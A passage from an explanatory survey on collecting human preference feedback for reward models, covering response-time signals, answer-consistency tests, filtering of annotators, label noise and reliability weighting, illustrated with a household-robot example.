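Here $\tanh$ is the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. If $v$ is zero, the mean time is $a^2$. Counting a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1, the mean choice is $\tanh(av)$, and dividing it by the mean time leaves

$$\frac{\text{mean choice}}{\text{mean decision time}} = \frac{v}{a}$$

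The choice probability follows the Bradley–Terry formula with a reward difference of $2av$. A reward model fitted only to choices therefore learns preference multiplied by caution, whereas the ratio gives preference divided by caution. Either quantity can compare preferences if caution stays the same.

### Haste, reading and distraction

Caution often changes. Suppose Ana's preference for clip A has a drift of 0.5 and her boundary is 1. Late in the evening she wants to finish, so her boundary falls to 0.7. The table shows what the project would record, with times in the model's own units. The last two rows keep her boundary at 1 but add time unrelated to deciding.

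| Situation | Chooses A | Mean recorded time | Reward difference from choices | Mean choice divided by mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 73% | 0.92 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| Hasty | 67% | 0.47 | 0.7 | 0.71 |
| Careful, with 1 unit of reading | 73% | 1.92 | 1.0 | 0.24 |
| Careful, with a 20-unit interruption in 1 of 20 answers | 73% | 1.92 | 1.0 | 0.24 |

Ana's preference is the same in every row. When she hurries, its strength as estimated from her choices falls by 30%, while its strength as estimated from the ratio rises by 43%. A project that used the ratio without checking whether she was hurrying would give extra weight to her most careless answers.

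In this simple case, the two measures together can correct the error. Multiplying them cancels the boundary and leaves $2v^2$, so

$$|v| = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\times 2av \times \tfrac{v}{a}}$$

For the hasty row, half of 0.7 times 0.71 is 0.25, whose square root is the correct 0.5. But estimating a choice probability requires many answers to the same query, and most reward-learning projects collect only one or a few. In simulations by Li, Zhang and colleagues, an estimator based on this correction performed less consistently than the plain ratio.

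Reading time makes preferences look weaker, and it affects strong ones more than weak ones. A preference with a drift of 2 is four times as strong as Ana's, but after one unit of reading its ratio is 0.65, only 2.7 times Ana's. Practice has the opposite effect, because people look more decisive as they learn to read the screen faster. The students who labelled Setswana tweets more than halved their time per tweet, but this doesn't mean their opinions had become twice as strong.

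Distraction is harder to correct because it affects only some answers. One long interruption in 20 answers changes Ana's mean response time as much as regular reading does. Logging when the app loses focus detects some interruptions, but not a conversation across the kitchen.

Decision time reflects what the evaluator believes she saw, even when it is measured perfectly. If the robot's arm hides the rocking glass, Ana may choose the faster clip at once. Treating her quick choice as a strong preference would push the reward model further towards the behaviour that endangers her crystal.

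### Where response time adds information

Response times help most when the choice is easy. With a boundary of 1, Ana would choose the weaker clip about once in 56 comparisons if the drift were 2, and about once in 3,000 if it were 4. Twenty answers would probably be identical in both cases, so choices alone could hardly distinguish the two preferences, but her mean decision time would fall from 0.48 at the lower drift to 0.25 at the higher one.

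Li, Zhang and colleagues applied this to a linear bandit problem, in which a system must find a person's favourite option within a limited time and each option's value is a weighted sum of its features. Their method divides the average choice by the average decision time for each query, then uses ordinary linear regression to estimate the weights. It identified the favourite more reliably than methods that used only choices, including one that concentrated on difficult comparisons. Difficult comparisons provide more information per choice but take longer to answer. Using response times could therefore make some easy queries worth asking, and evaluators would then face fewer near-ties.

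The researchers fitted the drift-diffusion model to each participant in three datasets of human choices and response times, then tested the method on answers simulated from the fitted models. The results therefore show how well the method can work when people behave as the model describes. Ignoring the time people need to take in the question made little difference in these tests. A constant delay shrinks the estimates of preference strength but keeps their order, which is often enough to find a favourite. The sizes of the estimates must also be right when a reward model has to weigh a small benefit against a rare disaster.

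In *Preference Learning with Response Time*, Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025) extended the approach to neural networks and to data in which no query has to repeat. Their method makes rough estimates of the reward and the expected response time, then fits the final reward with a formula designed so that small errors in those estimates have almost no effect. For linear rewards, they proved that the error when learning from choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, because people so rarely choose the option with the lower reward, and that it grows far more slowly when response times are included.

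Sawarni and colleagues' guarantees also assume the drift-diffusion model, and every response time in their experiments was simulated. One experiment used images from a collection of about 500,000 human preferences, but a separate AI model's scores generated both the choices and the times. They note that a constant delay is a common assumption for pictures, but the time needed to take in a text may depend on the text.

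Echenique, Fallah and Jordan tested a related method on real response times. For each answer, with choice $z$ (+1 or −1) and time $t$, the method penalises a predicted ratio $g$ by

$$\frac{t}{2}g^2 - zg$$

The penalty is lowest at $g = z/t$, so a quick answer pulls the prediction further from zero than a slow one. In the experiment, people chose between a smaller amount of money today and $10 later. The researchers trained a model on 100 choices from each person and used it to predict 40 others, with an average error of 6%. Training on response times as well as choices improved the predictions.

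Of the recorded times, 95% also fell within one standard deviation of the model's predicted mean. This is more than one would normally expect and suggests that the model predicted too much variation. The choice results are still more relevant, because they tested the model on real decisions it had not seen. But comparing two sums of money takes much less reading than comparing two chatbot answers.

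### Mixed groups and unfamiliar people

Dividing a group's average choice by its average response time can give the wrong preference when evaluators want different things. Suppose 70% of a group mildly prefers A, with a drift of 0.5, and 30% strongly prefers B, with a drift of −1.5. The average drift is −0.10, which favours B. Yet with a boundary of 1, A receives 52.6% of the choices, so a reward model trained on them favours A. The ratio also favours A, because dividing by time doesn't change the sign of the average choice.

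The 2026 paper by Echenique and colleagues solves this by weighting each answer according to its speed before averaging. The weight depends on the boundary. For a boundary of 1, their formula gives these values:

| Decision time | Weight of the answer |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 1.0 | 0.16 |
| 2.0 | 0.004 |

The quick answers of people with strong preferences then count for more, and the weighted average equals the true average drift for any mixture of preferences. This holds even if people are anonymous and each answers only once. The average may not be right for the project, though, because it lets a strongly committed minority outweigh a mild majority. That may suit a shared household robot better than a public decision where each person is supposed to have one vote.

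On the same kind of money choices, with 98 participants, the method's estimate closely matched the average of preferences fitted separately to each person. On a similarity measure where 1 is perfect, it reached about 0.998 with 5,000 answers, while the choice-only method levelled off at 0.993 to 0.994. The improvement is small in this dataset, where choices alone already did very well.

The method assumes that everyone has the same boundary, which it estimates mainly from the fastest answers. If people differ in caution, the estimate approaches the boundary of the least cautious people as the data grows, so a few hasty evaluators could distort the weights for everyone. Accidental taps are also a problem because the fastest answers get the largest weights. Echenique and colleagues suggest estimating separate boundaries for known groups, such as people who use different interfaces or do different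 tasks. They also correct for a constant reading time but leave reading times that vary from answer to answer to future work.

Response times may also help a system adapt to a new person. In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) trained GPT-2, a small language model, to infer someone's preferences from a few example answers without further training. They used real choices by 42 people. Each option was a pair of foods, and the person would receive one food at random from the pair they chose.

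| Examples from the new people | Accuracy with choices only | Accuracy with response times |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 58.1% | 60.5% |
| 8 | 62.5% | 66.7% |
| 16 | 63.1% | 70.5% |

In a separate test with simulated people, adding response times raised accuracy on unfamiliar preferences from 69.4% to 87.5%, but slightly lowered it on familiar ones, from 92.5% to 90.5%. Sun and colleagues also warn that response time may be hard to measure reliably in practice, but Echenique and colleagues say it takes essentially no extra effort to record. Both are right, because a system can easily save a time stamp but can't easily tell how much of the recorded time went into the decision.

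### ResponseRank and the gap between simulation and real annotation

Kaufmann and colleagues designed ResponseRank to handle unreliable response times. It uses only the order of the times and compares them only within groups where they should indicate preference strength in roughly the same way, such as one person's answers about texts of similar length. If Ana takes two, four and seven seconds to answer three similar queries, the method ranks her first preference as the strongest and her third as the weakest.

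Let $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$ be the reward differences that the model predicts for those queries, each measured in favour of the clip she chose. Training makes the following probability as high as possible:

$$\frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}+e^{s_3}+1}\times\frac{e^{s_2}}{e^{s_2}+e^{s_3}+1}\times\frac{e^{s_3}}{e^{s_3}+1}$$

This is the probability of picking the three queries in order of strength. The 1 in each denominator represents an artificial item with strength zero that always comes last, so the model learns that the chosen clip should have the higher reward. With a single query, only the last fraction remains, which is the Bradley–Terry formula. Answers without usable times can therefore stay in the training data as ordinary comparisons.

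The simulations used 50 training pairs, divided among five artificial groups with different speeds. ResponseRank matched the ordinary Bradley–Terry model with 61% to 83% of the data. The table shows how often each method predicted new choices correctly when it had all 50 pairs.

| How the simulation produced answers | Bradley–Terry | ResponseRank | ResponseRank with shuffled times |
|---|---|---|---|
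| No randomness | 77.7% | 82.1% | 69.0% |
| Random choices and times | 76.9% | 80.8% | 67.3% |
| Drift-diffusion model | 76.3% | 77.7% | 67.2% |

The advantage was smallest under the drift-diffusion model, where the response times were noisiest. Shuffling the times clearly reduced accuracy, and so did ignoring differences in speed between groups. In the drift-diffusion simulation, ranking all the times together reduced accuracy to 69.9%, well below the result without any times.

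The real test used MultiPref to train reward models based on an eight-billion-parameter language model. The researchers repeated each experiment 30 times and scored the results on RewardBench 2, a separate test of reward models.

| Signal used to rank preferences by strength | RewardBench 2 score |
|---|---|
| None (Bradley–Terry) | 52.6% |
| Response time | 47.2% |
| Random order | 47.7% |
| Annotator's own "clear" or "slight" | 53.2% |
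| Agreement among four annotators | 55.6% |

Response time was no better than a random order, and both were worse than using no ranking. On new MultiPref pairs, however, accuracy was 72.4% with response time, 72.2% with the random order and 70.9% with Bradley–Terry, so nearly all of the improvement over Bradley–Terry came from the training procedure. Without the random comparison, a team could easily have concluded that the times were useful.

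Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that MultiPref's form obscured the response-time signal. The recorded time also included stating the strength of the preference, judging helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and giving justifications. Someone with a strong preference might decide quickly and then spend a minute explaining why.

This could be a serious problem. As a rough example, suppose differences in preference strength change decision time by about three seconds, while reading and form-filling time varies independently by about 30 seconds. The correlation between total time and decision time is then only about 0.1. If both kinds of variation follow a bell curve, two total times are in the same order as their decision times about 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Sorting the texts into eight length groups, as in the study, removes some of the variation in reading time but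 none of the variation in how much people write.

The simulations had no such form. They computed response times directly from the difference in reward, with added noise and a fixed speed for each group. Their results show that ResponseRank can use a moderately noisy signal. In the MultiPref test, the log contained little signal to use. Neither result shows whether response time would work for chatbot comparisons with a simpler form.

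Of the other signals, stated strength produced a gain of 0.6 points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.414). ResponseRank could learn from these labels only by pairing a "clear" preference with a "slight" one from the same person, and a third of the comparisons had no suitable partner. Agreement produced a more convincing gain of three points and matched Bradley–Terry's final score with about 30% fewer pairs. But measuring agreement took four annotators per pair, so the total human work was higher.

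### Trying response time on a new project

Short robot clips are a more promising place to start than long texts. The 2017 evaluators needed only a few seconds per pair, so reading time would obscure less of the decision time. The app should show both clips for the same length of time, start the clock when the second one ends, and save the choice before asking anything else. If Ana can decide before the second clip ends, the app should accept her answer and mark it as early. Otherwise, her quickest decisions would all appear to take no time.

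The project shouldn't display a timer or pay people for speed, since either could change how cautiously they respond. It should also set a minimum plausible response time in advance and exclude faster taps from any analysis of preference strength.

Before training on response times, the team can compare them with confidence ratings and with answers to repeated items, where quick answers should be more consistent if speed reflects strength of preference. To decide whether to use the times, the team can then train three reward models on the same choices, one with the real times, one with times shuffled within each evaluator's answers and one without times. If the model with real times doesn't outperform both others on new queries, the project should train on the choices alone and keep the log for detecting haste and interruptions.

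## Checking that the answers reflect stable preferences

To find out whether an evaluator would give the same answer next week, researchers have to ask her again and change one condition at a time. Logs of what she saw, what she pressed and how long she took are not enough to establish this.

### Four kinds of answer

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) uses survey research to sort answers into four kinds. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people asked the same political question twice, months apart, often gave practically unrelated answers. Many had no opinion but answered anyway.

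| Kind of answer | Where it comes from | Ana's case | Main test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable preference | A view she already holds | She has worried about her crystal for years and presses A | Passes every test below |
| Constructed preference | Whatever comes to mind while answering | She has never thought about napkins, and judges the folding by neatness today and by speed tomorrow | Rewording |
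| No preference | The need to press something | She rates the robot's "Good evening" | Repetition |
| Artefact of the instrument | A confusing scale, unread text or screen position | She presses the left button without watching the right-hand clip | Reversed order |

A constructed preference can still be useful. If Ana chooses the neat napkins three times out of four, she has a weak preference that a reward model can learn from, as Ghafouri and colleagues accept. An answer that depends on the question's wording or an option's position on the screen is a problem, because the model then learns about the interface.

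### Repeating, rewording, reversing and comparing groups

A repeated query should appear after the person has had time to forget the original. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items between the original and the repeat.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) shows how much people's judgments can change in three days. Participants compared two chatbot responses to questions they had asked in the past, and one of the responses drew on stored personal information. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 pairs again and preferred the same response in 68% of cases, with a switch to "about the same" counted as a change. They repeated their choice in 74% of cases where they had first called a response "much better" and 59% where they had called it "slightly better", but with so few pairs this difference could be due to chance.

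A changed answer isn't always a bad sign. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), people labelled social influence techniques before and after a long annotation task. Their two sets of labels agreed only moderately (0.44, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), but some of the changes may reflect what they had learned in between. Near-perfect consistency can also be suspicious. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) found that an expert reader changed many labels when relabelling Sumerian myths months later, while AI models were more consistent. She suggests that unusually stable "human" labels may come from a model. The evidence is thin, with only one reader and three texts, but evaluators who paste queries into a chatbot would easily pass a repeat test.

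Checking answers by rewording a question requires two versions that mean the same thing. "Is this response helpful?" can be paired with "Does this response assist the user effectively?", but "Is this accurate?" can't be paired with "Is this accurate and complete?" because the second adds a criterion. The delivery-van experiments showed that even small changes of wording can shift answers, so a project should have several people check that the versions are equivalent.

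For reversed order, the same two clips return with their sides swapped. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) gives a scoring scheme that also works for people:

- The same clip wins both times, which is a consistent preference.
- The evaluator answers "equal" both times, which is a consistent tie.
- She answers "equal" once and picks a clip once, which is a partial disagreement.
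- She picks the same side both times, so the winner changes.

Four AI judges without an "equal" option picked the same side both times in 24% to 53% of pairs, even though the answers had swapped sides. People who do this may be guessing or may habitually favour one side. Someone who guesses will choose left twice about as often as right twice, while someone with a habit will mostly repeat the same side.

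*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) had people rate how similar two chatbot answers were, then repeated pairs after a delay with the order reversed. It also included pairs of identical texts to test attention. People agreed only weakly with each other about similarity of meaning (0.33), but each person's own ratings were stable, so disagreement between people is poor evidence that any of them lacks a settled view. If answers do change when a repeat combines a delay with a reversed order, either could be the cause, so the project should leave the order unchanged in half of the repeats.

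None of these tests detects differences in how people understand a criterion. If one evaluator always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean comforting, both pass. Psychologists look for such differences by testing for differential item functioning, which occurs when people with the same underlying view answer a question differently depending on their group.

Suppose owners in two cities rate how "careful" the robot was in the same clips, and one city gives lower ratings. Owners there may mind breakages more. To account for this, a researcher compares only owners who gave similar answers to other questions about breakages. If the cities still differ on "careful", one of them may read the word as "slow" or "tidy". According to *Differential Item Functioning* (2026), such a result is a reason to examine the question more closely, but doesn't prove that it is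 biased. Interviews with 10 to 20 evaluators can show how they interpret the question.

### How often people contradict themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for contradictions in two existing datasets. PRISM contains people's ratings of chatbot replies. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 people's ratings of how harmful the same 150 chatbot requests are, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues paired similar items that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the ratings differed by at least 15 points.

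| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 of 683 (19.9%) | 240 of 673 (35.7%) |
| Median person's share of inconsistent pairs | 56.4% | 36.7% |
| Average difference in rating | 23.7 points | 16.3 points |

Both columns should be read with caution. For PRISM, an appendix reports 43,933 similar pairs at the same similarity threshold, 55% of them inconsistent, so the true rate is unclear. The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of requests, and four of them differ in substance, so people had good reason to rate them differently. One researcher judged the other three pairs equivalent, and on those, 16.7% of people's paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request about overriding a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a rewording of it.

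The team then examined 44 cases in PRISM where someone gave different ratings to identical exchanges. They classified 25 as no preference, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a real but unsettled view. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. These proportions don't describe answers in general, because the team selected only contradictory cases. The team also classified cases partly by content, reasoning that nobody has a real preference about a greeting, so their finding that contradictions about greetings reflect no preference is partly circular.

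### Does filtering remove noise or people?

The paper's most striking result is that filtering out inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The filter did not use repeated items. It grouped the PluriHarms requests by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated for each person and theme

$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of the person's ratings within the theme}}{\text{expected variance in random sets of the person's ratings}}$$

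People below the median on this measure rated requests 13.2 points more harmful on average than people above it. The researchers then repeatedly drew groups of five from all the participants, from the more consistent half, and from the less consistent half, and took each group's majority vote on whether each request was harmful.

Counting only the more consistent half of voters changed 17 verdicts relative to votes drawn from everyone, and counting only the less consistent half changed 11. Since 17 of 150 is only 11%, the 18.6% must either add the two counts or leave out some prompts. The paper also doesn't compare these changes with the effect of removing a random half. Some verdicts would probably change anyway, because Li and colleagues deliberately filled PluriHarms with borderline requests.

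The measure can also penalise careful people. Suppose two people rate five privacy requests that range from harmless to dangerous. One gives 90, 95, 100, 95 and 90, and the other gives 10, 30, 50, 80 and 100. If random sets of ratings have a variance of 1,000 for both, their inconsistency scores are about 0.02 and 1.33. Even if both repeated every rating exactly a week later, the filter would keep the first person and drop the second, who distinguished between the requests. This would raise the average harm rating.

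Random answers could produce the same pattern, because someone who answers at random averages about 50, which looks lenient on a request that attentive people rate at 70. The link between inconsistency and leniency could therefore come from noise, careful distinctions or sincerely lenient views. To find out which, a project could explain the criterion to the people it removed and ask them to rate the same requests again. Consistently lenient answers would mean the filter removed a real view, while answers that still scatter across the scale would mean it probably removed noise.

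Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic and psychological traits hardly predicted inconsistency, so the filter is unlikely to exclude one demographic group. It could still exclude one side of a moral disagreement. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether such filtering improves a reward model.

Other filters have a similar weakness. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested three common methods on two datasets in which 15% and 19% of the annotators were known spammers. The methods often removed people who disagreed with the majority instead of the spammers. Removing fewer than 5% of annotators worked best, and removing more moved the average labels away from those of the genuine annotators. Most spammers were hard to distinguish from genuine annotators, and those who stood out tended to give fixed answers rather than random ones.

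Down-weighting inconsistent participants is less drastic than removing them. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a benchmark of robot behaviour, had each participant judge 20 scenarios twice and gave more weight to those whose answers were stable. This directly measures whether people repeat their answers, but it still reduces the influence of people who are sincerely undecided.

### When people don't notice a swapped choice

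An experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) suggests that asking people to confirm or explain an answer is a poor substitute for repeating the query, although it seems to take less effort. Fifty crowdworkers each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. After half of these choices, a new page showed them one answer, labelled as the one they had selected, and asked why they had chosen it. Four times per person, the page showed the answer they had rejected. People did not object in 182 of these 200 cases (91%). Psychologists call this "choice blindness". In the original experiment, which used photographs of faces, participants failed to notice 87% of swaps at the time.

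Each swap came after participants had chosen, on a page that did not show the original pair. Participants had to remember which of two unfamiliar texts they had picked, and trust their memory over the page, in order to object. The experiment therefore shows weak memory or self-monitoring, and perhaps reluctance to complain. It does not by itself show that the first label was wrong, since nobody judged the same pair again.

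Some of the evidence suggests that people had reasons for their first choices. In 69 cases, people who hadn't objected to the swap gave a justification that matched their original answer. In 42 cases it matched the substitute, and in 71 it was too vague to match either. Nine people never objected during the task but described the swaps in a questionnaire afterwards.

Asking people to explain their choices is also a poor way to detect a habit of choosing one side. Wu cites a 1977 report by Nisbett and Wilson in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. Showing the same options again in reverse order would have exposed the habit.

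A project also shouldn't rely on evaluators to notice when software records the wrong choice. Correcting a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples. People found the bug months after release by inspecting the data. Comparing raw clicks directly with stored labels is a better safeguard than asking evaluators to confirm their choices.

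### What swapped labels do to a reward model

Wu also measured how much wrong labels harm a reward model, whatever made them wrong. He randomly swapped some of the labels in a set of 160,800 comparisons from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, then trained two small reward models on the set, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion. The table gives results for the smaller model.

| Labels swapped | Fall in accuracy | Preferences reversed, compared with the clean model |
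|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 44% |

The reward margin, the average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers, fell much faster than accuracy. The smaller model's margin halved when 16.3% of labels were wrong, and the larger model's halved at 32.6%. Much larger reward models may tolerate more errors, but Wu did not test any.

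Random label errors shrink the fitted reward difference, just as guesses late in a long session do. If people choose A over B 90% of the time and 20% of the labels are then swapped, the difference drops from 2.20 to 1.05, but A still wins 74% of the recorded comparisons. Accuracy barely changes because it depends only on which answer has the higher reward. A uniformly smaller difference is fairly harmless, since a team can rescale the rewards. Reversed preferences are more serious and hard to detect from accuracy.

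Errors on close calls did the most harm. When Wu swapped the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, the smaller model reversed 40% of the clean model's preferences, compared with 23% when Wu swapped the 30% with the largest margins. This test is harsher than ordinary hesitation because Wu reversed every one of those close calls, while an unsure evaluator who guesses gets about half of them right. But systems that choose queries by disagreement tend to ask about close calls, so those queries are the most worth repeating.

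In a further test, the reward models picked the best of up to 64 chatbot responses to each prompt. With half the labels swapped, their picks were no better than random. The corrupted models' own scores still rose as they had more responses to choose from, so a team watching only those scores would have thought the responses were improving.

### What 80% agreement means

Suppose Ana answers a set of two-button queries in two sittings, with the sides balanced and the same error rate each time. Let $q$ be the probability that a label matches her stable preference. If her errors are independent, her answers agree when both are right or both are wrong:

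$$q^2 + (1-q)^2 = 0.8, \qquad\text{so}\qquad q = \frac{1+\sqrt{2 \times 0.8 - 1}}{2} \approx 0.89$$

Each label therefore matches her preference about 89% of the time. The equation has another solution, 11%, which would mean she usually presses the opposite of what she wants, and agreement alone can't rule that out.

The 89% is also a best case, because it assumes that every query is equally difficult. Suppose Ana always gives her stable answer on 60% of the pairs and guesses on the rest. She still agrees with herself 80% of the time (60% plus half of 40%), but only 80% of her labels match her stable preferences, and she may have no preference on the pairs where she guesses. By the formula that gave 89%, the 68% agreement in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* means that at most 80% of labels match, although the formula doesn't allow for the "about the same" button.

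The test does not detect a constant bias, because the bias affects both sittings in the same way. Suppose the robot's arm hides a rocking glass in one pair out of five, and Ana picks the wrong clip in those pairs as often as she picks the right one elsewhere. Her agreement is still 80%, but only 73% of her labels match what she would want if she could see the glass. Similarly, an evaluator who rates everything "good" agrees with herself 100% of the time.

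Memory can also raise agreement, since someone who recognises a query may repeat her earlier answer to appear consistent.

### Repeated items or expert labels

The usual alternative is to have an expert label some of the same queries. Liu and colleagues compared the two methods mathematically. Let $\eta$ be the share of queries that an annotator considers carefully, with coin flips on the rest. The chances of agreement are

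$$P(\text{agrees with expert}) = \frac{1+\bar{c}\,\eta}{2}, \qquad P(\text{agrees with herself}) = \frac{1+(1-\delta)\,\eta}{2}$$

Here $\delta$ measures how much a careful person still wavers, and $\bar{c}$ measures how strongly annotators and experts favor the same answers. If careful annotators and experts each prefer the same answer 90% of the time, $\bar{c}$ is 0.64. If each prefers it only 60% of the time, $\bar{c}$ is 0.04, and even a perfectly careful annotator agrees with the expert on 52% of queries.

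The next table uses these formulas to estimate how many checks it takes to distinguish a fully careful annotator from one who is careful on 80% of queries, with a 5% risk of mistaking either for the other.

| Check | Agreement if fully careful | Agreement if careful on 80% | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, clear preferences (90%) | 82% | 75.6% | About 440 |
| Expert, close calls (60%) | 52% | 51.6% | About 170,000 |
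| Repeats, little wavering ($\delta = 0.2$) | 90% | 82% | About 200 |
| Repeats, as steady as the three-day retest ($\delta = 0.64$) | 68% | 64.4% | About 1,900 |

Liu and colleagues found that even an ideal expert test would need 100 to 500 inspected labels per annotator on three of four real datasets, where most preferences were vague. With that much checking, the experts might as well do the labelling themselves. Repeats are more informative whenever $1-\delta$ is greater than $\bar{c}$, and the researchers expect $\delta$ to be small. The three-day retest suggests that $\delta$ is not small, at least for personal preferences about chatbot answers. It also suggests that the 15 to 20 repeats per person that Ghafouri and colleagues recommend may be too few. Spotting someone who guesses on everything takes about a dozen repeats if careful people are 90% consistent, but about 80 if they are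 only 68% consistent.

The assumption that spammers answer by coin flip is another weakness, because the spammers Fleisig and colleagues could identify tended to give fixed answers. Swapping the sides on which the options appear exposes an evaluator who always presses left, and long runs of one label also suggest fixed answers, but neither check catches an evaluator who always prefers the longer text.

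Expert labels work best on queries with a clear answer. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) recommends questions that look like ordinary queries but have nearly certain answers. In an experiment with crowdworkers, these questions were better at revealing careless work than the usual attention checks, which tell people to give a particular answer. A project can use repeated queries for matters of taste and expert-labeled queries for visible mistakes and hidden flaws.

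### Keeping, reweighting, re-asking or discarding

It is safer to deal with individual answers or sessions before excluding a whole person, because the same evaluator may have firm preferences about broken glasses and none about napkins.

| What the checks show | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer after repetition, rewording and reversal, and good results on queries with known answers | Stable preference | Keep, including minority views |
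| Repeated answers vary but lean one way | Weak or constructed preference | Reweight by recording how often each side won |
| Later answers differ from early ones but agree with each other | Learning, or a change of mind | Keep the later answers and re-ask the early queries |
| Answers change with an equivalent wording | Constructed preference | Re-ask about each criterion separately |
| Groups with similar views answer one question differently | Different readings of the criterion | Re-ask with the criterion defined and examples |
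| Answers scatter on greetings or other trivial content | No preference | Discard the item for everyone |
| Same side wins whichever clip is there, or every item gets the same rating | Habit or inattention | Discard that session's answers and re-ask another evaluator |
| Repeats agree, but answers to queries with known flaws are wrong | Constant bias or a misleading view | Discard the affected answers, fix the view or briefing, then re-ask |

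## Training a reward model when the feedback state varies

After a project discards careless sessions and re-asks doubtful queries, the remaining answers still come from people who varied in fatigue, haste and mood. The training procedure can ignore these differences, give less weight to less reliable answers, use the recorded context as an input, or try to infer unrecorded states.

In the table, $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model and $R(A)$ is the reward of clip A.

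| Treatment | Probability of choosing A | Data it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool everything | $\sigma(R(A)-R(B))$ | Choices only | Confuses reliability with reward and averages away real differences |
| Weight by reliability | $\sigma(\beta_k[R(A)-R(B)])$, where $\beta_k$ is the reliability of person or state $k$ | A record of who answered or in what state, plus repeated pairs or known answers | Trusts mistakes that most people share and distrusts minority views |
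| Condition on context | $\sigma(R(A,C)-R(B,C))$, where $C$ is the recorded context | The context of every answer, and many answers in each context | Misses whatever the log left out |
| Infer a hidden state | $\sigma(R(A,z)-R(B,z))$, averaged over likely values of the hidden state $z$ | Several answers from the same person in the same state | Can mistake a habit or an error for a wish |

### How pooling reverses a ranking

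Suppose Ana's reliability factor is 2 when she is fresh and 0.5 when she is tired. She values a clip of a careful cleaning 1 point more than a clip of a routine one, and a clip of an excellent cleaning 2 points more than the routine one. If she always compares the careful and routine clips while fresh, she picks the careful one 88% of the time, since $\sigma(2 \times 1) = 0.88$. If she always compares the excellent and routine clips while tired, she picks the excellent one only 73% of the time, since $\sigma(0.5 \times 2) = 0.73$.

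A pooled model converts 88% to a reward gap of 2 and 73% to a gap of 1, so it ranks the careful clip above the excellent one. Collecting more answers on the same schedule only makes this error look more certain. Online collection can produce this schedule by accident, because an agent that improves during a session behaves best near the end, when evaluators are most tired.

Showing the pairs in random order prevents the reversal. If Ana judges each pair fresh half the time and tired half the time, she picks the careful clip in 75% of comparisons and the excellent one in 86%. The pooled gaps are then 1.1 and 1.8. They are in the right order, but the excellent clip's advantage is still too small relative to the careful one's.

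Repeating the same pairs in both states provides more information because it reveals how reliable the feedback is. The log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, are useful here because they convert a choice probability back into a reward difference.

| Pair | Fresh | Tired | Log-odds, fresh and tired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful and routine | 88% | 62% | 2 and 0.5 |
| Excellent and routine | 98% | 73% | 4 and 1 |

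In both rows the fresh log-odds are four times the tired ones. Since the clips did not change, the factor of four must come from Ana's state. The data fit reliability factors of 2 and 0.5 as well as they fit 1 and 0.25, because halving both factors and doubling every reward gives the same log-odds. Doubling every reward doesn't affect the ranking, so the project can set the fresh factor to 1.

One pair is not enough to estimate the ratio. With 100 answers to the careful pair collected in the tired state, the log-odds of 0.5 have a standard error of about 0.2, so the estimated ratio could easily be 3 or 7. A project should estimate a single ratio across many pairs, and probably across many people.

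### Separating reliability from reward

In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) proved a general version of this result for several experts, each with a personal reliability factor. With unlimited data, the rewards and factors can be determined, apart from a common scale, a common sign and a constant added to every reward, if two conditions hold. First, comparisons must connect all the clips, directly or through other clips. Second, the experts must be connected, directly or through other experts, by pairs of clips that two experts both judged and that differ in reward. Fresh Ana and tired Ana can count as two experts here.

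Without exact repeats, the recorded context can help. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) models reliability as a function of context and multiplies it by the reward. The paper fixes part of that function in advance because the data could not otherwise separate the two factors. The remaining conditions are easier to meet if the context is independent of the answers shown, because the context and the answers then each need only vary enough on their own. Random order creates this independence when the context is the position in the session. The paper's algorithm alternates between updating the reward and the reliability, and its guarantee holds only if it starts close enough to the true values.

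A calibration phase is simpler. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) gave people a known reward to judge by and estimated their reliability from their answers, using four rewards with five queries each. Ana's app could ask her to judge a few clips only by how many glasses the robot moved, at the start and end of a session. This assumes that she is about as reliable with a standard she is given as with her own.

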